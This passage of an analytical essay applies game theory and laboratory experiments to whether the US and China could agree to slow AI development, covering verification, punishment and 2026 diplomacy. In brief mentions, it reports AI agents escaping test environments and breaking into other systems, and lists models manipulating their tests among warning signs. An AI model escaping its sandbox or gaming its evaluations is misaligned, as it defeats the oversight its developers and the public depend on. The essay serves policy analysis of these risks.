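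Believing in the danger was therefore necessary for cooperation but not enough. The 10 per cent result doesn't carry over directly to AI, because nobody in the experiment could lose more than €40, and it might well be worth giving up a great deal to avoid a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. But the result applies to a government that expects AI accidents to be rare and survivable. Such a government could refuse a limit without misunderstanding its rival or wishing it harm.

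### A threshold that nobody can locate

The students in that experiment could not talk to one another, which may explain some of the failures at 90 per cent. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let 400 students at the University of Magdeburg announce their intentions before they acted. The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

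In some groups the threshold was 150 chips and everyone knew it. In others a computerised spinning wheel set it after the purchases, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What the students didn't know | Groups that avoided disaster | Average proposal | Average number of chips bought | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
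|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 | 98% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 | 98% |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 | 18% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference, but cooperation broke down when groups didn't know the threshold. Of the 20 groups in that position, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the best of the other four had a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it. The 20 groups proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, then bought about half as many chips. In a questionnaire afterwards, students said they had used their proposals to get other people to contribute.

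A student who knows that the threshold is 150 and expects the other nine to buy 15 chips each will buy the last 15. They cost €6 and return 75 cents, so refusing to buy them would save €5.25 but lose €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, however, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member. With the 5-cent payment, an expensive chip is worth 20 cents to each of the ten members, or €2 to the group, but it costs its buyer €1. The game is then a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, because each member does better by leaving the expensive chips to others, even though each would end up €14 better off if everyone bought 20 chips than if nobody bought any.

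A little uncertainty need not have this effect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculate that cooperation is an equilibrium as long as

width of the range ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*)

where *X* is the loss from disaster, *c* is the price of an expensive chip and *b* is what each chip pays its buyer. With a loss of €15, the dividing line is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. They tested it on 500 more students. With a threshold between 145 and 155, a range of 10, four groups in ten made themselves completely safe and each of the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. With a threshold between 140 and 160, not one group escaped. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 80 to 55 per cent between these two versions.

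Under the formula, a large enough loss can make up for not knowing where the threshold is, which is some comfort to people who think AI could kill everyone. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, the dividing line would be 105 chips, and cooperation would still be an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. But players who doubt that the loss is real give it less weight. If the students had thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the €15 loss was real, the expected loss would have been €1.50 and the dividing line 1.6 chips. The students couldn't have had such doubts, because even those who didn't know the size of the loss knew that it was at least €10.

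### Where AI becomes uncontrollable

Nobody can say at what point people would lose control of an AI system, because there are no past cases on the scale that treaty advocates fear. The point also moves as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, a dangerous model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 10^26 in two years. Better methods of control would move the point the other way.

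Accidents also leave room for disagreement about the danger. In the months before September 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta escaped from their test environments and got into other people's systems. Reddy, in The Indian Express, blames badly designed test environments, but someone else could reasonably take the same incidents as a sign that people are already losing control of AI.

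AI also differs from the chip game in that one state acting alone can cause a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose AI advances in steps, and a state that takes the next step alone gains a lead worth 5 points while its rival loses 5. One of the steps ahead is fatal, and if either state takes it, the lead becomes worthless and each state loses 30. As in the RAND model, the danger is the same whether one state races or both do.

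| Where both states think the fatal step is | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next step | −30 | 0 | −30 | −30 | Nothing to gain by racing |
| One of the next three, equally likely | −6.7 | 0 | −10 | −13.3 | Trust dilemma |
| One of the next ten, equally likely | 1.5 | 0 | −3 | −7.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In every row, the catastrophe is equally bad and both states are certain that it lies ahead. The rows differ only in how precisely the states can locate it. When it could lie at any of ten steps, a state that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 5 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 30. On average, this gamble benefits the racer but leaves the two states worse off overall.

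Two states in the last row might plan to race for now and stop when the danger is closer. After seven safe steps, only three would remain, and the states would be in a trust dilemma. But there is a 70 per cent chance that the fatal step is among the first seven.

### Whether a warning helps

A warning that narrowed the range in time might do better. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this on 240 people at the University of Western Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of six played ten rounds, much as in Milinski's experiment. Each player had $40 and lost 90 per cent of whatever remained if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the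 range.

| Information about the threshold | Average total paid in | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124 | 70% |

The vaguer warning had very little effect. The precise one seems to have helped a good deal. Payments rose after it by a statistically significant amount, although with ten groups in each condition the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, which was just $22 per member.

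An AI hacking another company is more like the vague warning. Governments can learn from it that present systems can get out of hand, but not how close we are to one that nobody can stop. Vague warnings may still be worth giving, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none.

### Students and governments

All these players read the same instructions and knew the danger was real. Governments can disagree about whether it is, and officials who decide to race may expect other people to bear the consequences. The sums were small, and most of the games lasted minutes. The players had equal wealth, while one of the two leading AI states is months ahead of the other.

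More importantly, a student who kept the money gained only the money, while a state that defects from an AI limit may gain power over the states that comply. The experiments lack this first-mover advantage, so they probably make cooperation look easier than it would be for states in an AI race.

The number of players also matters. In a group of ten students, one who anonymously contributes too little can hope that the others will make up the shortfall. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives China and the United States as examples of emitters so large that the world may be unable to avoid a climate threshold without them. Each country matters even more in AI, because restraint by everyone else can't undo what one of them builds.

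But governments have years to negotiate, expert staff and ways to punish a breach, none of which the students had. The laboratory results do somewhat resemble real diplomacy. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments endorsed a limit of 2°C of warming and then pledged cuts too small to meet it. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in their groups with an unknown threshold, though governments had many other reasons to pledge too little.

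### What Beijing fears

By 2026 the American and Chinese governments disagreed about how great the danger was and how soon it might arrive. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Americans who hope for a joint slowdown wrongly assume that Chinese policymakers share their worries. American AI leaders fear that *recursive self-improvement*, the cycle of AI improving AI, might soon escape human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and have made slower progress, so they believe rapid self-improvement is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on securing supplies and getting more of the economy to use AI.

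Chinese officials worry most about political and social dangers. They don't want deepfakes of their leaders, chatbots that contradict the official position on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, or a mass movement that could bring down the Communist Party. Companies have to register most new public models with the government and pass tests before releasing them. Testing what a chatbot says about Tiananmen Square doesn't limit how capable it is, so China can regulate AI strictly without seeing any reason to slow it down.

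Chan finds limited signs of change. Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and a senior official at China's internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American escapes. Cyberattacks have also alarmed Beijing, especially since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was much better at carrying them out than earlier models.

Fear of AI doesn't always favour restraint, though. According to the Associated Press, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that AI threatened the country's infrastructure, and he singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This fear of what a rival might do with AI makes holding back alone look more dangerous, which raises P − S. A fear of losing control of one's own AI lowers T instead.

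Some Chinese restraint may not depend on what the Americans do. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If they restricted access because they feared what hackers would do with the models, they would be playing something closer to a harmony game, at least on that question.

### Washington and the September summit

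President Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. He has often said that whichever nation leads in AI "wins". According to Reddy, Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was, with the Justice Department reining in companies if necessary, and he rejected international cooperation on AI in his speech to the United Nations that month.

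Officials were more flexible in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had just held an AI dialogue when Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

The summit produced two modest agreements on AI, a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The fact sheet included no limits on what either country could build.

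Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a large lead will pause to avoid a much less harmful catastrophe than a state level with its rival would. A president who believes he is more than a year ahead and still refuses to slow down probably sees little danger in moving fast. He may also doubt that the lead would survive a pause, which was Sacks's argument.

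### The change of tone in November

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi again called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

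This time Trump moved toward Xi's position. The day after their meeting, he announced that the United States and China would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he gave no details. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports these remarks and another from the same week: "whoever wins SI wins."

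Bessent described a more specific understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should begin without them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included it. Bessent also said that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, and that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Like Chen, he was describing a danger from the rival's AI.

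It is hard to tell how much Trump's beliefs had changed. WGCU notes that a growing number of technology outages had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House cyber director, and that voters of both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre construction. A president can respond to either without believing that AI might escape human control. In Shenzhen he also called the technology "almost completely good".

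In the Magdeburg experiment, students who didn't know the threshold made generous proposals and then bought few chips. The leaders' statements in November were also proposals. In the same week, the United States tightened its controls on computer chips, and neither government gave up any AI development. Another meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December and could produce details of the guardrails.

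Even a sincere change of mind in Washington might not stop the race. Suppose the American government came to agree with those AI executives who think the takeoff is close, and believed the fatal step was one of the next three. If China still believed it was one of the next ten, the United States would be in a trust dilemma and China in a prisoner's dilemma, so both would still race. Chan therefore proposes that the two governments explain to each other which risks they see before they debate a slowdown or an arms control treaty. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. Such an acknowledgment would help most if both governments already feared losing control and each doubted that the other did. It would do less to persuade a government that considers the danger remote.

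### The industry's calls for a slowdown

The strongest demand for restraint in 2026 came from people who build AI. AI company employees launched the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July. In September, Amodei called for the world to slow down until people understood the risks better, and Chan reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the plan. Altman and Amodei repeated the case for international cooperation at the United Nations.

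These calls don't by themselves show that the companies are in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, too, each player prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race and would sign a rule that bound everyone. The two dilemmas lead to different choices only when the others are already holding back and a player has a chance to cheat. No AI company has yet been in that position, so the companies' support for a common limit can't show what they would do.

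Critics in both countries see warnings about AI as a way for the other to gain an advantage. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, arguing that Beijing would be delighted to watch Washington scare America into slowing down. Amodei's September essay called for cooperation with China but also for keeping advanced chips from it. The Associated Press reports that China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", while the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

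The Chinese objection has some force. Suppose a limit would freeze an American lead, adding 2.5 points to the United States' payoff from mutual restraint and subtracting 2.5 from China's. With the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual restraint would then be worth 5.5 to the United States, more than the 5 it could get by racing alone, so the United States would be in a trust dilemma. China would get 0.5 from mutual restraint and 1 from an open race, so it would prefer the race. American supporters of such a limit could be sincere about the danger and still be proposing something that China had no reason to accept.

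There is evidence that the fear is sincere. The employees who signed the petition have less to gain from a cartel than their companies do, though many own shares. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", several months before OpenAI existed, so he had no lead to protect. But he then set out to build it, which suggests that a sincere fear of AI doesn't stop people from racing when they expect others to race.

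Willingness to accept limits that go against one's own interests would be better evidence of belief in the danger than any statement. Amodei's November plan for American legislation would bind Anthropic along with its competitors, which is some evidence that he believes in the danger. Relaxing the chip controls in exchange for limits that both sides could check would be a harder test, because it would give up part of the American advantage. Amodei wants to keep the controls, which could mean that he is seeking an advantage, or that he thinks a lead over China gives American companies time to slow down safely.

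## Whether detection and punishment can hold an agreement together

A state that would gain by cheating on an AI limit may still comply if it expects its rival to find out and respond. Game theorists model this as a game that the same two players play repeatedly. Cooperation in such a game doesn't require the players to care about each other, trade with each other or fear the same catastrophe.

### How soon cheating has to come to light

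In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two states, each might adopt a *grim trigger* strategy, holding back until it discovers that the other has cheated and then racing permanently. The strength of this threat depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight a state gives to a payoff one round later. At δ = 0.9, 10 points in the next round are worth 9 today. A state may discount the future because it is impatient, because its leaders expect to lose office, or because the game might end first.

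If nobody discovers a cheat for *n* rounds, it gets T in each of those rounds and P in every later one. A state that never cheats gets R throughout. Cheating doesn't pay when

δ^*n* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 0.5. A state that cheats gains 2 points a round until its rival finds out and loses 2 points a round afterwards, so the agreement holds only if the state values the rounds after discovery at least as much, in total, as the rounds before.

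| Rounds before discovery | Discount factor needed if T = 5 | Discount factor needed if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The time inspectors take to find cheating varies. If they have the same chance of catching it in every round, and T is 5, that chance must be at least (1 − δ)/δ for a state to comply. For a state with a discount factor of 0.9, the minimum is about 11 per cent. With T at 20, the minimum for the same state is about 94 per cent.

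A government might not carry out such a harsh punishment. After catching its rival, it would usually do better to accept an apology and go back to 3 points a round than to race forever for 1 point, and a rival that foresaw this would have less to fear. Accidents can also set off the punishment. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of something that looks like cheating, two states that never forgive have only a 35 per cent chance of keeping their agreement for ten years. If they instead raced for a fixed period and then returned to the limit, the agreement would survive such errors better, but the punishment would deter less.

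### When AGI ends the game

Punishment takes time, and AGI might arrive first. Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to many rounds, in each of which AGI arrives with probability 1 − *p*. The first country to develop it gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and the game ends. Until then, ordinary AI progress pays an interim return in each round: *C* to each country if both hold back, *D* to each if both race, and *F* to a country that races alone. A grim trigger sustains restraint when

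*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

As in the one-shot model, *c* is the loss from the added danger of racing and (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is the expected prize. Here the prize is multiplied by 1 − *p*, the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond. If AGI arrives later, the rival speeds up too and the cheater loses its advantage.

In the earlier example, the prize was 1.6, so a danger of 1 was too small to prevent a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the interim returns are the same at either speed and that a round lasts a month. If cheating goes unnoticed for *n* months, restraint holds when *c* is greater than 1.6(1 − *p*^*n*). The longest delay that an agreement could survive is then:

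| Chance of AGI each month | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 9 months | 2 months |
| 30% | 2 months | Less than a month |

Inspectors who took six months to find a secret project could therefore protect an agreement while AGI was far off but not when it was close. An agreement could also fail from the start if both states knew which round would be the last and that round was a prisoner's dilemma. Neither would hold back in the last round, whatever had happened earlier, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive prevents this chain of defection.

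Abraham and colleagues find that a long wait for AGI makes cooperation possible if *C* is greater than *D*, meaning that countries gain more per round from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. But *D* may be greater, because faster development also brings better products to market sooner. If *c* is 1, the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent and *F* equals *D*, restraint fails once mutual racing gives each country about 0.1 points more per round than mutual restraint. That is small compared with the 10 points for reaching AGI first, but a country that held back would lose it in every round.

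In the model, AGI is also equally likely to arrive whether the countries race or hold back. A limit that worked would presumably delay AGI and leave more time for punishment, while cheating would bring AGI closer.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

The threat of punishment can't hold an agreement together if states can't detect cheating, and David Sacks has said that the United States couldn't verify China's compliance. Whether he is right depends largely on what the agreement limits.

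Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory, follow it to a known data centre and check later that it was still there. They could also compare the data centre's electricity use with the work its operator had declared. Satellite images can show the power lines and cooling equipment of a large undeclared site.

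A low cap on training compute is much harder to check than a high one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so 1,000 of them could exceed that cap in a month. They would need little more than a megawatt of power and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A thousand is about 0.1 per cent of the advanced chips that the United States had approved for Chinese companies by May 2026. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months and draw over 100 megawatts.

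A state relying on the guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie propose would have to trust a device that its rival might have helped to design. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two such processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also test one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them, but with 100 tampered devices the chance would be below 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but a poor defence against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

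*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative new technology, though some would take a lot of preparation. Research on algorithms is probably the hardest thing to monitor, because a small team can do it with few chips and carry the results in their heads. Data centres that serve customers can also train models, so inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. An inspector who sees enough to be sure what the chips are doing might also learn how the rival builds its AI.

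### What the first defector gains

Instead of counting rounds, Aarne and Petrie ask how likely the first state to defect would be to win the race that followed. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If one state cheats, the other responds by racing, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. Otherwise one state wins, which is worth *U*, and the first defector has a chance *w* of being that state. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable when

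*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for *U* and 10 per cent for *d*, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. They think that inspectors who discovered a breach quickly could keep *w* close to 50 per cent, because the rival would start racing before the cheat got far ahead.

Even immediate detection wouldn't deter a state that badly wanted to win. With *w* at 50 per cent and *d* at 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile when *U* is above about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie say that *U* could be from 2 to 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they had. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between such states and ones that mostly want to keep what they have, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

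They also state that once *d* is above 1/*U*, cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chance of winning, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. If *U* is 4 and *d* is 50 per cent, the agreement would be stable under their rule. Yet a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.8 from cheating, so it would cheat. The risk of catastrophe would have to be above 75 per cent to deter every state.

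Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes agreements look more stable than they are. If defeat were worth 0.5, a party would need only a 61 per cent chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile.

The design of the agreement also affects *w*. If chips only report their activity, a state can break the rules, but its rival will soon know. Both could then use their large data centres for prohibited work, so the agreement could collapse into a very fast race. If the chips block prohibited work, most cheating becomes impossible, but a state that found a way round the block could get far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

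The same inequality applies to joining. On Aarne and Petrie's numbers, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race would expect 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. They suggest that the laggard could make concessions to bring the leader in, which here would have to be worth at least 8 per cent of the agreement's value.

### A ban without inspectors

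The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, prohibits making and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

By 1974 the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly worked on weapons while publicly making medicines. Leitenberg and Zilinskas reconstruct its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the plant but couldn't prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

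That was 14 years after the convention came into force. In the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can hold despite a 14-year delay only if the yearly discount factor is at least 0.95.

Faster discovery might not have stopped the programme either. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The United States therefore faced payoffs close to those of a harmony game, and Moscow had little reason to fear that it would rearm in response. AI is different, since hardly anyone doubts that Washington would race if it caught Beijing cheating. Abraham and colleagues cite the convention as an example of adversaries showing restraint because they recognised a danger. That seems to describe the American decision much better than the Soviet one.

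Inspection is also difficult for both biological weapons and AI because permitted and prohibited work can use much the same equipment. A vaccine factory can make weapons, and a data centre can train a permitted model one month and a prohibited one the next.

### Trade as the penalty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It punishes countries that stay out by banning members from trading with them in these chemicals and in certain products that contain them. Scott Barrett, an economist who later ran the Magdeburg experiments with Dannenberg, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this penalty changed the payoffs of the game.

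Suppose a country saves 2 points by staying out of an agreement, but loses 0.05 points of trade for every partner that joins. An outsider loses 1.5 points when there are 30 members, so it stays out, but 2.5 points when there are 50, so it does better to join. As in a trust dilemma, there is one equilibrium in which every country joins and another in which none does. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. All the members of the United Nations eventually joined.

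Other factors besides the trade penalty also discouraged defection. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. The American government also expected the health benefits of cutting these chemicals to outweigh the expense even if other countries did nothing. The gain from defecting was therefore much smaller than it may be in AI.

Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that should have been out of production, had been rising since about 2012. The next year, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Finding the source took years even though the gas was drifting across borders, and a secret training run would leave no such trace in the air.

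An AI treaty could use chips in the same way. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control most of what a country needs to make or buy advanced chips, so together they could shut out nearly any country that refused to join. Losing access would be a serious threat to a third country hoping to catch up while the two leaders held back. The threat would be weaker against China, which already has to do without many of these chips and has spent years preparing to do without the rest. Nobody could cut off the United States in this way, though China could withhold rare earths.

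### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, proposes a more direct punishment. It argues that a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, starting with spying and cyberattacks on training runs. They could go as far as bombing data centres. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* and says it already describes relations between the great powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear what they would attack and how they would escalate, and that they build data centres away from cities.

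Under this proposal, states would deliberately stay vulnerable to each other, whereas trade makes them vulnerable as a side effect. Sabotage could also protect a state that holds back while its rival races, which ending trade can't do.

Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an attack works 60 per cent of the time. A successful attack leaves the racer with 0 and gives the attacker back the 3 points of mutual restraint. The attacker loses half a point whether or not the attack works. The racer's payoff (T) then falls from 5 to 2, and the attacker's (S) rises from 0 to 1.3. If the payoff when both sides race (P) stays at 1, both greed and fear are gone and the game is harmony. But if the attack risked a war and the attacker lost 2 points instead of half a point, attacking would be worth −0.2 on average. The racer would know that the attacker would do better to accept defeat and get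 0.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. A nuclear attack is obvious, and the victim retaliates after it. Under the proposal, a government would have to strike before its rival succeeded, using intelligence about how close a secret project was to success. It might be too late if it waited for proof, but acting on a rough guess could start a war over an ordinary training run.

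Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Copies of a model can survive the destruction of the data centre where a company trained it, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips the company needs to try again. The threat of sabotage would give each state a reason to bury its data centres and scatter its chips, which would make attacks less likely to work and inspections harder.

The threat of attack is probably most useful as support for an agreement that both states want, since a state that cheated would risk being attacked as well as losing the agreement. It seems a poor substitute for an agreement, because a state that can't tell whether its rival is cheating also doesn't know when to attack.

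### A hotline with little to report

The American and Chinese proposals of 2026 rely on much gentler measures. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would mainly help stop an accident from looking like an attack, and it carries no penalties. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. In the earlier example, two unforgiving states had a 35 per cent chance of keeping an agreement for ten years. If the channel halved the yearly risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, their chance would rise to 60 per cent.

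In the same article, Stephen Wu, an investor, says the channel still needs a definition of an incident and a decision about who sits at each end. Triolo noted that it also depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments.

*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The main American testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the job of supervising AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

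MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each side should share its methods for testing and controlling AI and adopt whatever it finds useful, without waiting for the other to do the same. They don't want the talks to produce a bargain. Their model is the 2024 joint statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In their account, each government had its own reasons for that policy, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

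This is a sensible way to handle harmony games, and some AI safety measures probably are harmony games. A laboratory that learns how to keep its agents inside a test environment benefits even if its rivals don't learn to do the same. But a state that would rather race whatever the other did would not accept a cap on its most powerful models in this way. MacCarthy and Schonander leave red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have built some trust.

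### Wagman's brakes

Wagman thinks the two countries don't need to trust each other. They would agree beforehand on warning signs and on what each would slow or stop if those signs appeared, rather than negotiate how fast AI may advance. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, a sudden rise in chip use, or developers no longer being able to tell what their systems were doing.

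Agreed warning signs could help with the problem that defeated the students in Magdeburg, who didn't know where the danger began. But the students automatically lost their money if they missed the threshold, while a state that passes a warning sign faces no automatic penalty, so somebody still has to notice and respond. Most of the signs are also visible mainly to the company concerned, which would have a reason not to look closely.

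Another problem is that Wagman's brakes would apply when AI was beginning to improve itself quickly. Punishment is weakest then in the RAND model, because the game may end before a rival can respond. A state that meant to comply might do better to accept inspectors years before it expected to need the brakes.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the rational choice. Before turning to AI, Wagman chaired a group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them. No treaty requires this of the banks, yet many governments have changed their laws to get off a list. The method works less well on large countries. The task force suspended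 Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 deals mainly with American companies, which a government can punish, whereas states have no government above them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the plan's main parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

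The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety by January. A law would spare American companies the risk of delaying alone. Some members of Congress, including Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to go further and ban superintelligence.

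Such a law wouldn't slow China. If each 90-day waiting period delayed the next American model by 90 days, and Chinese companies kept up their pace, two waiting periods would use up most of the seven-month lead that Finke estimates. To slow China, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, an end to Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, and better protection against distillation and the theft of model weights.

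Amodei would keep these controls even while the two countries cooperated on safety. China would therefore face them whether it raced or held back, so the controls couldn't serve as punishment for breaking an agreement.

Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, but Wagman points out that their presence doesn't tell a rival government whether a laboratory is complying. The evaluators could be more useful for an agreement with China if they reported some of their findings to both governments, or if each country let the other choose a few of them. Either arrangement would require the laboratories to admit people they now treat as potential spies.
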